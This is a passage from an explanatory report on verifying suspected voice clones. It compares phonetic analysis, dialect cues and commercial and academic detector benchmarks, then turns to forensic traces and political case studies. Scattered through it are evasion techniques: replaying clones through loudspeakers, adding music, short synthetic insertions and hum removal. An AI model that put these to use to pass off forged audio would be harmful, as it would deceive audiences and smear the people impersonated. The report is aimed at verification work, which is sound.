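| Fake clips | 0 | +3 points |

The only statistically significant gains were the control group's, on all clips and on real clips, so the results give no evidence that the lesson worked. They also don't show that the article was better than the lesson, because the control group was small and the study assigned whole classes to each group.

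The trained students did say "unsure" less often, but they seem to have become more inclined to call clips fake. Among the clips they had been unsure about before the lesson, they later identified 85% of the fakes correctly but only about 20% of the real clips. If they called most of the other real clips fake, their answers barely distinguished real clips from fakes. Kirk's warnings about dialect clones had a similar effect on his Scottish listeners. CISAAD's *Publications* lists no later trial of the training.

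The claim that the cues work across dialects is also largely untested. In *Deepfake detection*, a teaching exercise from the same project, Evered states that pitch, pauses, breathing and audio quality generalise across English dialects and to some extent across languages. That is plausible for breathing, since everyone breathes, but neither UMBC study reports results by dialect. Evered leaves out consonant bursts, which can mislead listeners who don't know the dialect. Many British speakers end *cat* with a glottal stop, and a listener who expects a released *t* could mistake this for a voice-cloning error.

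### One vowel at a time

A phonetician can compare a clip with the supposed speaker's own speech and learn things that general signs don't reveal. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Forensic deepfake audio detection using segmental speech features*, using six speakers of American English, three women and three men. Recordings of four speakers came from YouTube interviews, and those of the other two came from clean, publicly available speech collections. The researchers cloned each voice with ElevenLabs and Parrot AI and generated more than 250 sentences per speaker.

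Software matched each transcript to its recording, and people checked the result. The researchers then measured the first three formants at the middle of each vowel. For each speaker and vowel, they fitted one statistical model to the real measurements and another to the cloned ones. Each model describes how often particular combinations of formants occur. A new vowel with measurements *x* then has the likelihood ratio:

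LR(x) = probability density of x in the model of real speech / probability density of x in the model of cloned speech

They repeated the procedure with three measurements of the whole voice: pitch, the formants of all vowels pooled, and MFCCs, which are numbers that summarise the sound's spectrum from moment to moment. As a baseline, they tested how well each measurement separated two real sessions by the same person, which for the YouTube speakers were usually more than three years apart. The table shows the lowest and highest equal error rates among the six speakers.

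| Measurement | Real speech or clone | First or second real session |
|---|---|---|
| Vowel in *foot* | 4.4–15.1% | 16.8–28.3% |
| Each speaker's next-best vowel | 10.5–27.8% | 19.1–35.9% |
| Formants of all vowels pooled | 21.1–37.6% | 25.1–43.9% |
| MFCCs | 27.5–36.7% | 34.9–48.9% |
| Pitch | 31.4–42.1% | 36.9–45.5% |

The vowel in *foot* best separated clones from real speech for all six speakers. Clones of a speaker's first session were easier to distinguish from that session than a recording the speaker made years later. A perfect clone should have been harder to distinguish, so the clones had lost some detail of the speaker's pronunciation.

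Measurements of the whole voice hide such errors by averaging over them. One woman's clone matched her pooled formants almost perfectly but pronounced the vowel of *father* further back in the mouth than she did. Pitch is also easy for software to copy and varies with a speaker's mood and health. The MFCCs differed much more between two people than between a person and her clone. In their abstract for the 2026 forensic phonetics conference (IAFPA, 2026), Linda Gerlach, Amaia Sagasti and Anil Alexander reported similar trouble with Qwen3-TTS, a newer system that anyone can run offline. In their example from seven British English speakers, the pooled formants of the real and cloned speech overlapped substantially, as did the scores from speaker comparison software.

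A newsroom could not simply apply the error rates for *foot* to a disputed clip. Yang and colleagues trained their models on clones from the same software they were testing, but an editor rarely knows which software a forger used. The editor could ask a phonetician to clone the cleric's voice, but those clones might contain different mistakes from the forger's. The models also need many vowels from both real and cloned speech, while a 25-second clip may contain only one or two examples of the most revealing vowel.

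In the baseline comparison, real speech from two different years was also distinguishable. Neither comparison measures how often the method would mistake a genuine recording from another year for a clone, so a cleric whose vowels have changed since the reference recordings might look synthetic.

Yang and colleagues speculate that cloning software fails to capture differences between dialects and between individuals. They did not compare dialects to test this, and recording conditions are another possible explanation. The error rates for *foot* were 4.4% to 7.5% for the YouTube speakers and 11.1% and 15.1% for the speakers with clean recordings. Background noise could have affected both the formant measurements and the clones, making real and cloned speech easier to tell apart.

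A version of the method that wasn't tailored to one speaker did much worse. Carolina Lins Machado, Xin Wang and Junichi Yamagishi looked for signs of fakery common to many speakers, using formants, pitch movement, voice quality and other measurements that an expert could explain to a court. In preliminary tests on the 2015 collection, their best model had an equal error rate of 31.7% on types of fake included in its training data and 45.8% on new ones, according to IAFPA. The two studies used different data and software, so comparing them doesn't prove that knowing the speaker makes the difference. Still, a verification team has reason to collect good recordings of the supposed speaker before asking a phonetician for help.

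### When a clone changes accent

Wormald, Gibb-Reid and Hughes write in *Forensic phonetic methods in authentic and synthetic sample comparison* that forensic laboratories lack robust ways to detect clones, especially across accents. In their project at the University of York, they combine phonetic analysis with software and assume that the examiner has a genuine recording of the speaker. They recorded 16 people, four each with southern British, Yorkshire, Scottish and Hong Kong accents, and cloned their voices with ElevenLabs.

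In the first results, from the IAFPA abstracts, text-to-speech clones generally moved towards standard southern British or American speech. The Yorkshire speakers used the same vowel in *trap* and *bath*, but their text-to-speech clones used different ones, as many people in the south of England do. The clones also separated the vowels of *foot* and *strut*, which the Yorkshire speakers pronounced alike. Scottish and Hong Kong clones inserted an *r* between vowels, as some English people do in "law-r-and order", although the real speakers never did.

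For voice conversion, the researchers used one Yorkshire man outside the group as the source for all the clones. His pronunciation largely survived, so southern speakers' clones lost the difference between the vowels in *trap* and *bath*. This supports the earlier conclusion that a forger can supply a convincing dialect by choosing the right source speaker. In another study at the conference, Hope McVean played converted voices to 212 people, who were more likely to accept a voice as the target's when the source speaker had the target's dialect. They were also more likely to accept it when the source and target had a similar voice quality, even if their dialects differed.

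A dialect expert would know to look for these kinds of error, and other experts can measure them, which they can't do with a general feeling that a voice sounds wrong. But the most common one, a shift towards the standard accent, is weak evidence of cloning because real people make that shift too. The extra *r* in a Scottish voice is stronger evidence, if the man doesn't use it elsewhere.

The York analysis was exploratory, and the researchers knew the origin of each recording they compared, so it doesn't show how often an expert would spot the errors in an unlabelled clip. According to the group's news page, FSS@York, its members took part in a British government-backed detection challenge in January 2026 and received a commendation for explainability. The page gives no accuracy score.

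### The missing test of dialectologists

No published study appears to have tested dialectologists on current clones of people who speak their own dialect. Malinka and colleagues gave experts a blind test in two languages, but did not test dialects. The York researchers have clones of dialect speech but have not yet reported a blind test. Kirk tested Scottish listeners on Scottish voices, but the listeners were not experts. At the 2025 conference, Emily Verry, Ben Gibb-Reid and Amelia Gully announced a plan to compare linguists, computer scientists and other listeners. They expected the linguists to do best, but had no results to report, and their plan did not match listeners to voices by dialect.

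The result would probably depend on how the forger made the clone. If a text-to-speech clone of a Yorkshire speaker used different vowels in *foot* and *strut*, a Yorkshire dialectologist could report that specific feature. The Czech examiners had no such feature to guide them when they heard the ElevenLabs sentences without reference recordings. If the forger had used voice conversion on a Yorkshire speaker's speech, the dialectologist would probably have to rely on breathing, voice quality and other general signs.

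## How well do automatic detectors handle dialects and real-world recordings?

Software can search a recording for signs of synthesis without knowing who the speaker is or where they come from. The best detectors now make almost no mistakes on clean, fully synthetic speech. But propaganda recordings are often noisy, compressed or partly edited, and may be in a dialect that developers have rarely recorded.

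### From labelled clips to a verdict

Developers train a detector on examples. In *UZH-CL at ArA-DF 2026*, Farhadipour, Vukovic and Motlicek (2026) describe one they built for a contest in detecting fake Arabic speech. They started with a large neural network already trained on ordinary speech and added a small set of adjustable values, less than 1% of the total. Training software then adjusted those values to reduce mistakes on 22,500 clips labelled genuine or fake. A mistake on a genuine clip counted three times as much as one on a fake.

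A detector learns from sets of fake and genuine clips, and it can use any difference between them. If all the fakes start abruptly and the genuine clips start with a moment of silence, it can rely on the silence to tell them apart. *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences* (Gris, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research found detectors relying on silence, the amount of data per second in the file and even what the speaker says. A detector that has learned such a shortcut does well only on clips where the shortcut works.

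For each new clip, the Zurich system produces one number for "genuine" and one for "fake", and the score is the difference between them. A standard formula converts such a score into a percentage:

probability of "genuine" = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 becomes 50% and a score of 2 becomes 88%. At best, the percentage is accurate for a set of clips that resembles the training set and has the same share of fakes.

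A badly chosen threshold for labelling clips as fake can make a good detector inaccurate. In *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake clips of English-speaking public figures. Its equal error rate was 7.25%, so at the right threshold it would have classified about 93% of the clips correctly. At the threshold the researchers applied, it classified only 56% correctly.

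### What the benchmarks contain

Researchers compare detectors on benchmarks, which are shared collections of real and fake clips. The best known come from the ASVspoof contests. The early test of a forensic phonetician used clips from the 2015 and 2019 ASVspoof collections. More recent benchmarks include ML-ITW, which Li and colleagues collected from social media, and Deepfake-Eval-2024, which consists of suspicious clips that circulated in 2024.

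| Benchmark | What it contains | What it lacks | A leading result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | Studio English, with fakes from 2018 or earlier software | Current clones, social media audio | 0.15% equal error rate |
| ASVspoof 5 | 680,774 clips based on audiobook readings, 16 kinds of fake, phone and compression effects | Social media audio, partly edited speech | 0.14% equal error rate |
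| In-the-Wild | 38 hours of 54 public figures on YouTube | Languages other than English, recent clones | 2.6% equal error rate |
| Deepfake-Eval-2024 | 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages | Cloning software released since 2024 | 89% accuracy |
| ML-ITW | 28 hours of 180 public figures, in 14 languages on seven platforms | Arabic | 11.1% equal error rate |

Another collection, MLAAD, covers dozens of speech generators and many languages. It includes Arabic but not a broad range of dialects, according to *ArFake* (Elsetohy, Ehab and colleagues, 2025). Developers also train detectors on MLAAD, as the Zurich team did with its Arabic clips, and a detector's score on clips it has trained on is a poor guide to its performance on unfamiliar ones.

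The low error rates on both ASVspoof collections may not carry over to other benchmarks. The detector with an equal error rate of 0.15% on ASVspoof 2019 had a rate of 7.25% on In-the-Wild and 49.4% on ML-ITW, which is about the same as guessing. When Li and colleagues trained the same design on a more varied collection of celebrity voices, the rate on ML-ITW fell to 27.7%.

The 11.1% error rate in the table is for ARCAS 290M, a commercial detector that its developers tested in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026). Its error rate on ASVspoof 5 was 0.14%, compared with 0.38% to 0.79% for four other commercial detectors. ARCAS is far more accurate than the academic detectors on social media clips, but its error rate on those clips is still about 80 times as high as on ASVspoof 5.

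ML-ITW varies the languages, the cloning software and the sound quality together, so it can't show which of them makes detection harder. In their Brazilian study, Gris and colleagues isolated the effect of the software by cloning the voices of 40 members of the country's lower house with ten systems, using the same 2,000 sentences each time. DF-Arena-1B, the best of the three detectors they tested, caught every clone made with the text-to-speech systems XTTS-v2 and Chatterbox, but only 48% of those made with a newer one, Qwen3-TTS. A forger who tries several programs can therefore reduce the chance of being caught by this detector to about half.

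### False alarms and missed fakes

A detector can have high overall accuracy and still often flag genuine recordings as fake, which can discredit them. One of the older detectors in the Brazilian study classified about 91% of all clips correctly but flagged 94.5% of the genuine ones as fake. Its accuracy was high only because nearly 95% of the test clips were fake.

Podonos, a company that tests speech technology, publishes both rates for commercial detectors. Its test contains 2,262 genuine and 2,262 synthetic English clips, averaging just under five seconds, and each detector uses its default threshold. These are some of the October 2026 results, as given by Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*:

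| Detector | Genuine clips flagged | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|
| ARCAS 290M | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Resemble DETECT-World | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Hiya | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Pindrop | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Hive | 2.4% | 30.5% |
| Reality Defender | 53.7% | 3.6% |
| NII AntiDeepfake (free to download) | 0.4% | 58.6% |

Hive and Reality Defender make opposite mistakes. A "fake" verdict from Hive is strong evidence that a clip is fake, with a likelihood ratio of about 29, while the same verdict from Reality Defender has a ratio of only 1.8. Reality Defender also gave no verdict on 17% of the clips, and its rates cover only the rest.

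We can use these figures to estimate roughly how informative one check in the Jeremy Moss case was. Hive did not flag that clip. On the Podonos test, it left 97.6% of genuine clips and 30.5% of fakes unflagged, so genuine clips were 3.2 times as likely as fakes to go unflagged. If Hive was equally accurate on the Moss clip, its result should have lowered a 50% suspicion of cloning to about 24%, which is useful evidence but not nearly enough to clear the recording. GetReal's detector, which Hany Farid used on the same clip, isn't on the leaderboard.

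The leaderboard's test is easier in some respects than checking recordings in a newsroom. Its genuine clips come from three public collections of read speech, which developers may have used for training. Vendors can also see their results before deciding whether to publish them. Results also vary between tests. On another leaderboard, DFBench, Resemble AI's system ranked first, wrongly flagging 5.6% of genuine speech and missing 1.1% of fakes.

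### Clips that journalists wanted checked

The closest thing to a record of real political cases comes from TrueMedia.org, a non-profit detection service that journalists and fact-checkers began using in April 2024. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from media that people submitted to the service or flagged on social media. Users often submitted clips because they couldn't tell whether the clips were real, so the benchmark probably contains many hard cases.

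The best of eight commercial audio detectors classified 89% of the recordings correctly. It missed 16% of the fakes and, judging from its other scores, flagged about 7% of the genuine recordings, so a "fake" verdict from it has a likelihood ratio of about 12. The three free detectors were at best slightly better than guessing. After the researchers retrained them on part of the collection, the best one reached 86% accuracy, so much of the commercial detectors' advantage may have come from more suitable training data.

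The result for commercial detectors probably overstates their performance. The labelling team first looked for the original source of each recording and for reports by professional fact-checkers. If that failed, they labelled a clip fake only when it had some suspicious feature, such as implausible content, and at least two commercial detectors also flagged it. The detectors therefore helped determine some of the labels they were tested against. The team also left out recordings they could not classify, which are the ones an editor would most like help with. The commercial detectors were December 2024 versions, and both detection and cloning have improved since.

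DF-Arena-1B did much worse on recordings of the Brazilian politicians. It flagged 42% of the genuine recordings and 75% of the fakes, including partly edited ones. Its "fake" verdict had a likelihood ratio of 1.8, slightly below the 2.0 for ordinary players in the 2026 listening game. Gris and colleagues took the genuine recordings from the chamber's official archive. Nobody had tampered with them, but they had echo and were made with varying microphones.

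### Unfamiliar dialects and languages

Detector developers expect unfamiliar accents to cause false alarms. Zee Fryer, a data engineer at Reality Defender, told the Mozilla Foundation that when a detector is given a new accent, "it may classify a voice as a deepfake". The company trained its detector partly on Mozilla's public recordings because they include many accents. Fewer sources measure the problem than warn about it, and the measurements don't all agree.

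The most direct tests are in Arabic. One part of ArA-DF 2026, the contest that the Zurich team entered, measured how well detectors handled a change of dialect. The organisers' detector had an equal error rate of 14.5%. The Zurich system, which combined several detectors, reached 2.0% and came sixth.

Differences in recording quality may explain much of what looked like a dialect problem. One of the team's individual detectors had an error rate of 0.04% on clips similar to its training data and 9.3% on the dialect test. When the team added noise, echo and other distortions to the same training clips, its error rate on the dialect test fell to 3.0%, although the training data contained no new dialect speech. A similar detector trained on about 100,000 Arabic clips instead of 22,500 did no better, at 3.3%.

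Elsetohy and colleagues trained a detector on seven Arabic dialects and tested it on an eighth, repeating the procedure for each dialect. The detector correctly classified 88.5% of clips in the hardest dialect, Palestinian, and 93.5% in the easiest. When the training data included all eight dialects, it correctly classified 96.9%. Neither Arabic study separates false alarms from missed fakes, so someone testing a recording like the al-Ahli call could not tell whether the extra mistakes were false alarms. Elsetohy and colleagues also did not include a Syrian dialect, and the nearest to Suwayda's was Jordanian.

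ARCAS caught 741,577 of 741,594 fakes in Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Telugu. That test collection contains no genuine speech, so a program that labeled every clip fake would have scored higher. On the social media clips in ML-ITW, ARCAS flagged only 0.3% of the genuine Hindi speech but missed 21% of the Hindi fakes. Both tests included Hindi, so the difference must come from the cloning software, the speakers or the sound quality.

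Polish is the clearest case of false alarms concentrated in one language. Selvarajan and colleagues ran ARCAS on audiobook readings in eight languages and on fakes made from them. It flagged 22.3% of the genuine Polish clips but no more than 4.4% in any other language. Polish fakes were only about four times as likely to be flagged as genuine Polish clips, compared with over 200 times in German, where 0.3% of genuine clips were flagged. The language itself may not be responsible, since a few readers' microphones or the processing of their recordings could have had the same effect.

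Which other languages are hardest depends on the detector. In ML-ITW, one academic detector had an equal error rate of 16% in French and another had 80%, so the second tended to score French fakes as more genuine than real speech. Some languages had few clips, so their figures are rough. ML-ITW also treats Chinese as a single language, and its 14 languages include none from sub-Saharan Africa. An editor could infer nothing from a good score on ML-ITW about how a detector would handle a clip in Hausa, and little about how it would handle one in Mandarin with a strong regional accent.

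The evidence on whether accent affects detectors is mixed. The Brazilian researchers chose eight speakers from each of the country's five regions, and the equal error rate differed by only 2.3 percentage points between the best and worst regions. The detector wrongly flagged many politicians, but they came from all over the country. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) reports that a detector accepted genuine speech equally well whatever the speaker's ethnicity, location or first language, and that its few mistakes involved poor recordings. However, Gris and colleagues cite an audit in which most of six detectors showed bias by sex, age and accent. *SCDF* (2025) found that fakes of older speakers were more likely to escape detection, which would help anyone cloning an elderly cleric.

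The conflicting results are compatible if bias depends on the individual detector and its training data. A newsroom can test its own detector on a few hundred undisputedly genuine recordings in the relevant dialect, preferably with audio as poor as the disputed clip's. If the detector flags 60 out of 300 as fake, a flag on the disputed clip is very weak evidence that it was cloned.

### Phone lines, noise and loudspeakers

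The best detectors now handle ordinary compression well. On ASVspoof 5, ARCAS classified at least 99.69% of clips correctly under each of 12 conditions, including simulated phone calls and the compression that messaging apps use. It did worst on clips compressed in two different ways, as can happen when people repost them. In a separate test, ARCAS had more trouble with YouTube audio, flagging 4.1% of genuine clips as fake and missing 6.4% of the fakes made from YouTube audio, although its equal error rate on podcasts was only 0.28%.

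Background noise mostly makes cloned voices harder to detect. When Gris and colleagues added loud background voices to the Brazilian clones, DF-Arena-1B missed 22% of those it had caught before. Music may be worse. It raised the share of missed fakes by 26 percentage points in Chandra and colleagues' retrained detectors. Music is also easy to add, and many propaganda videos already have it.

Cleaning up a recording can mislead a detector just as badly, because much noise-removal software now uses neural networks to rebuild the speech. After Gris and colleagues ran the genuine parliamentary recordings through one such program, Resemble Enhance, DF-Arena-1B flagged 98.9% of them as fake. A journalist who enhances a faint recording should therefore run the detector on the original file.

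The same detector flagged 94.8% of genuine recordings after conversion to the OGG format but only 18.7% after conversion to MP3, fewer than the 42% it had flagged before any processing. Most of the recordings available for conversion had already been through enhancement software, so these figures don't isolate the effect of compression. But the large difference between two common formats suggests that the score depended heavily on something other than the voice.

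*Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* reports that detectors make more errors as clips get shorter. The Podonos results suggest that five seconds is enough for the best systems, but Reality Defender rejected every clip shorter than 1.5 seconds. A longer clip doesn't necessarily help. DF-Arena-1B examines only the first four seconds of a file, so the last 21 seconds of a 25-second recording go unchecked unless the operator cuts it into pieces.

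Playing a clone through a loudspeaker and recording it again is a simple and effective way to hide it from detectors. Selvarajan and colleagues tested the detector ARCAS on clones from 11 recent systems. It caught 99.8% of the original files but only 57.6% of those replayed and re-recorded on phones, laptops and earbuds. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of replayed genuine speech. *AUDDT* (2025) reports that an older detector judged only 8.7% of replayed clips correctly.

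Replaying a clone also makes it sound like a poor-quality secret recording, and the new file carries the metadata of the phone that recorded it. The iPhone metadata in the Moss clip therefore can't rule out a replayed clone, though it is no reason to suspect one.

### One false word

Most detectors give a single score for a whole file, so they can miss a small synthetic insertion in otherwise genuine speech. Selvarajan and colleagues measured this on a collection of recordings in which a language model had rewritten parts of real sentences and cloning software had generated the new words in the original speaker's voice.

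| Synthetic share of the clip | Fakes that ARCAS caught |
|---|---|
| All of it | 99.97% |
| At least half | 95.1% |
| 25–50% | 65.2% |
| 10–25% | 26.7% |
| Under 10% | 4.0% |

ARCAS raised no false alarms on the 10,573 genuine clips in this collection, so a flag would be excellent evidence of synthetic speech. But the detector will almost certainly miss a two-second phrase that a forger inserts into a 25-second clip, because the phrase makes up only 8% of the recording.

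In another collection, software had replaced one word in each sentence. ARCAS detected about a third of these edits. It detected all of them when the whole file, including the genuine words, had passed through the editing program's neural compression, evidently because it was responding to the compression rather than the false word. Genuine speech that has been through similar compression could therefore also be flagged as fake, and in one such test ARCAS flagged 4.9% of real recordings.

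Gris and colleagues tested edits that a propagandist might make. They had a language model choose the smallest change that would alter a politician's meaning, such as "approved" to "rejected", and used cloning software to voice the new words. The detector DF-Arena-1B flagged 9.5% of the edited recordings. Cutting each recording into overlapping four-second pieces and keeping the most suspicious score raised that to only 16%. The detector had flagged 42% of the unedited originals, so a flag was evidence that a recording had not been edited. The researchers don't explain this, but it is very unlikely that the score was measuring traces of synthesis.

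### How much a detector's answer is worth

Unlike listeners, detectors don't tire, they produce the same result for the same file every time, and researchers can test them on millions of clips. The best detectors are far more accurate than people on fully synthetic speech, and even the reference detector used by Müller and Choong easily beat their players. An editor who refused to use a detector would give up some of the strongest evidence available.

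The case against treating the output as a verdict is that its value changes enormously with the recording. These likelihood ratios for ARCAS follow from its error rates in four of the tests above:

| Test | "Fake" favours a fake by | "Genuine" favours real speech by |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | over 600 to 1 | about 1,800 to 1 |
| Social media clips (ML-ITW) | 19 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Clips replayed through a loudspeaker | 91 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
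| Polish audiobook readings, with whole and partial fakes | 4 to 1 | 9.5 to 1 |

If a clip has been replayed, a detector's verdict of "fake" is still strong evidence, but a verdict of "genuine" is weak. For the Polish readings, the reverse is true. An editor can't tell which case applies unless she knows something about how the recording was made, which is often what she is trying to find out.

A detector's score can be close to certain and still wrong. Among the fakes that ARCAS missed in ML-ITW, the median score was 0.007, on a scale where 1 means certainly fake. Lowering the threshold a little would not have caught most of those clips, and an editor who saw the scores would have felt reassured.

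Using several detectors helps less than it seems to, because many share training data and underlying networks. The Zurich team found that scores from its detectors built on the same network had correlations of 0.85 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Detectors that the team had trained on other datasets had lower correlations, of 0.46 to 0.62, and adding them reduced errors. Three tools that all classify a clip as genuine may therefore provide little more evidence than one, unless their developers used different data and methods, which vendors rarely disclose.

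## What do the rest of the recording and its history reveal?

In August 2026 a newspaper linked to Tehran's municipality said Iran had released no audio of its new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, because foreign intelligence agencies could use a recording to find him. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran avoiding release of Mojtaba Khamenei audio fearing he may be located* lists the traces that worried the Tehran newspaper, including the room's echo, interference from the electricity grid, the microphone's imprint and noise from ventilation or generators.

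An examiner who doesn't know the speaker's dialect can still use the same traces to authenticate a recording. She checks whether they are consistent with each other and with the account that came with the file.

### Breaths

People usually breathe at grammatical breaks when they speak, and more deeply before a long sentence. Older text-to-speech systems often left breaths out or put them in odd places.

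*Every Breath You Don't Take* (2024) describes a detector that relies on breathing. A program trained on podcasts finds the breaths in a recording, and a simple model then classifies the recording by their frequency, length and spacing. The detector made no errors on its test set. A much larger neural network had an equal error rate of 99% on the same recordings, but reversing its answers would make it nearly perfect. The network could evidently distinguish the real recordings from the fakes, so they may have differed in more than their breaths. The fakes were also synthetic speech that news outlets had used, which nobody had designed to pass for a leaked conversation.

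Forgers can now easily add breaths to a cloned voice. CosyVoice 2 accepts written cues for breaths and laughter, and ElevenLabs' third-generation model accepts cues for sighs. Forgers can also paste in breaths from a real recording, or use voice conversion, which turns their own speech and breathing into the target's voice but may distort some of the breaths.

Genuine recordings can lack breaths too. Phones and messaging apps suppress quiet sounds between words, radio producers cut breaths out, and a five-second clip may not contain any. A breath in the middle of a word is therefore better evidence of a fake than a lack of breaths.

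### Rooms, microphones and background noise

A voice reaches the microphone directly and again after bouncing off the walls. How long the echo lasts depends mainly on the size of the room and how much sound its surfaces absorb. A common approximation is:

T = 0.161 × V / A

T is the time in seconds the echo takes to fade by 60 decibels, V is the room's volume in cubic metres, and A is the area of open window, in square metres, that would absorb as much sound as the room does. The echo lasts about half a second in a living room of 50 cubic metres with an A of 16, and 1.6 seconds in a hall of 1,000 cubic metres with an A of 100.

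A cough or a scraping chair in the hall has much the same echo as the speaker's voice, though distant sounds echo more. If the coughs echo for 1.6 seconds and the voice for only half a second, somebody may have combined two recordings.

Sound engineers can apply the recorded echo of a real room to any voice. Some cloning software copies an echo automatically. In 2023 Microsoft researchers reported that their system VALL-E preserved the acoustic surroundings of the voice sample. The simplest method is to play the clone through a loudspeaker in a suitable room, so that the voice shares an echo with any coughs in the room. An examiner might still notice the loudspeaker's weak bass, or a second echo if the clone already had one.

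Microphones also leave traces. Phone microphones weaken low frequencies, and cheap components distort loud sounds, so in a real recording a shout may distort while a murmur stays clear. A forger who applies the same filter to the whole clip won't reproduce that difference, but one who plays the clone into a phone probably will.

Background noise is most useful when the speaker reacts to it. People raise their voices as a lorry passes and stop talking when a door slams. A forger who adds traffic from a sound library has to make the clone react at the right moments, or choose sounds that nobody would react to.

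### Mains hum and cuts

Electrical wiring produces a faint hum at the frequency of the mains, 50 hertz in most countries and 60 in North America, and at multiples of that frequency. The frequency drifts slightly as demand for electricity changes, and the drift is nearly the same across a whole grid. An examiner can therefore date a long recording by comparing its hum with the grid's records, though a 25-second clip is usually too short. Working out where on the grid a recording was made is much harder.

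Hum can help to locate a cut even in a short clip. Lawrence Abu Hamdan, the founder of Earshot, says that anything added to a recording will most likely leave irregular breaks in the electromagnetic interference (Chijioke, 2025, *Tips and tools for conducting forensic audio investigations*). If an editor cuts a word lasting 0.413 seconds from a recording with a 50-hertz hum, he removes 20.65 cycles of the hum, so it jumps by about two-thirds of a cycle at the join. A cut of 0.42 seconds removes exactly 21 cycles and leaves no jump. The editor can also filter out the hum and lay a new one over the finished recording.

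Other signs of a cut are an echo that stops short, a breath that is cut off, and a sudden change in background noise. An editor can hide all of these under music.

In a study reported in an IAFPA abstract, Molly Schutten and Amelia Gully tested whether hum survives voice cloning. They used ElevenLabs' 2024 voice conversion software to give two people the voice of a third. Hum in the source speakers' recordings did not carry over to the clones. Hum in the third person's voice sample left a similar trace, but it covered a wider band of frequencies than real hum and often dropped in and out abruptly. An examiner who only checks whether a clip contains hum could therefore mistake a clone for a real recording, but measuring the hum might expose the clone. The study involved only three speakers, and a forger could remove the hum from the sample before cloning the voice.

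Courts have relied heavily on tests for editing. In another study from the same collection, Honglin Cao and Danyang Li examined 497 Chinese judgments from 2016 to 2020. In 65% of the tests for editing, examiners reported "no evidence of editing", and in 26% they went further and called the recording "unedited". Usually a test can justify only the more cautious wording, because a careful cut may leave no trace. The researchers found only three cases in which a second laboratory re-examined a recording, and in all three it contradicted the first. These cases were not typical, since the re-examinations followed complaints about the original findings, but they give a news editor reason to want a second opinion when a lot depends on the answer.

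### The Maharashtra clips

Earshot, which had found that the two voices in the al-Ahli call were on separate channels, applies such methods to three political disputes in its 2026 newsletter, *In and around the voice*.

The first concerns an election in the Indian state of Maharashtra. At 10.58 pm on 19 November 2024, hours before voting began, India's governing party, the BJP, started posting four audio clips on X. The clips purported to be conversations involving two opposition politicians, Supriya Sule and Nana Patole (Niranjankumar, 2024, *BJP posts fake AI audio clips of Sule and Patole*). The BJP presented them as proof that the two had used bitcoins from an old fraud to influence the election (Baruah, 2024, *Audio clips of Sule & Patole shared by BJP likely AI-generated*).

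Earshot judged from the breaths in the clips that they were synthetic. Indian fact-checkers' Deepfakes Analysis Unit had reached a similar conclusion using four automatic detectors. According to BOOM, the unit found that three clips were AI-generated and that one showed little evidence of manipulation. *Supriya Sule and Nana Patole involved in alleged Bitcoin scam* (Alam, 2024) identifies this unresolved clip as a short one attributed to Patole. BOOM also found that the voice attributed to a police officer didn't match his interviews on YouTube, which suggests that the voice was either a poor clone or another person's.

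*Results Summary*, a note on Sule's clip by the detection company Dimplify, also identifies a linguistic clue in the odd pronunciations of the names "Gupta" and "Aditi". It attributes the clip to voice conversion because the audio matches Sule's voice and tone, but a text-to-speech clone can match them too. If the forger did use voice conversion, the source speaker must have breathed, so the software or a later edit must have caused any unnatural breaths.

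Sule's cousin Ajit Pawar, who knew her well, disagreed with the fact-checkers. He said he recognised the voices, according to India TV. His judgement is weak evidence, because a clone is meant to sound like the real person and Pawar, an ally of the BJP in the election, had a political interest in the answer.

### A meeting in Tehran

The second dispute concerns the American and Israeli strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026. The Telegraph obtained a leaked recording in which a man describes the attack to a meeting in Tehran on 12 March. The Jerusalem Post names him as Mazaher Hosseini, the head of protocol in Khamenei's office. He says Khamenei's son Mojtaba survived because he had gone into the yard and was on his way back upstairs when missiles hit the building.

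The Telegraph said the recording had been independently verified, but The Probe said in *Leaked audio claims Mojtaba Khamenei survived US–Israel strikes on Iran* that it could not confirm the recording. Earshot judged the recording likely authentic because of shared room resonance.

Iranian officials later gave similar accounts in public. Mohsen Qomi, another official in the leader's office, said that Mojtaba Khamenei had moved to a courtyard minutes before the blast, according to Arab Times' *Iran Denies Health Rumors on Khamenei Aide, Confirms Injury* (2026). A week later, Hosseini himself told supporters that Khamenei "was on the stairs when the blast knocked him on the ground", as quoted in NewsTimes' *'He was on the stairs'* (2026). He had been at the compound during the attack, according to Bernama's *Iran’s Supreme Leader In ‘Full Health’ After Injuries In US-israeli Attack* (2026).

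A forger without inside knowledge would have been lucky to guess the yard and the stairs. But the officials spoke after the leak, so they may have been following a story that was already circulating. Their statements are also better evidence for the story than for the voice being genuine, because anyone who had heard Hosseini's account could have repeated it. Small differences between the versions mean little, since even news reports of what Hosseini said in public differ. Bernama reports that he said Khamenei had injured his kneecap, while The National's *How injured is Mojtaba Khamenei* (2026) reports that he said it was an ankle, and both cite the same Iranian news agency.

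### A senator's voice messages

In May 2026 The Intercept Brasil published voice messages in which Flávio Bolsonaro, a senator and presidential hopeful, asks the banker Daniel Vorcaro for money for a film about the senator's father, former president Jair Bolsonaro. Vorcaro was by then in jail over a huge fraud. Based on incidental sounds, Earshot judged that the recording it examined was most likely authentic.

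The events after publication are stronger evidence than any background noise. Hours before the messages appeared, Bolsonaro told journalists that he had no association with Vorcaro, according to Newsday (2026). BSS's *Brazil presidential hopeful denies wrongdoing in ties to jailed banker* (2026) notes that he afterwards defended the request as a son seeking private sponsorship and did not dispute that the recording was authentic. Andreoni, Teles and Brito report that a source close to the federal police investigation told Reuters the messages were among records the police had seized. Bolsonaro didn't confirm every sentence, but an investigator could use the seized records to check for cuts.

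### How far Earshot's methods can go

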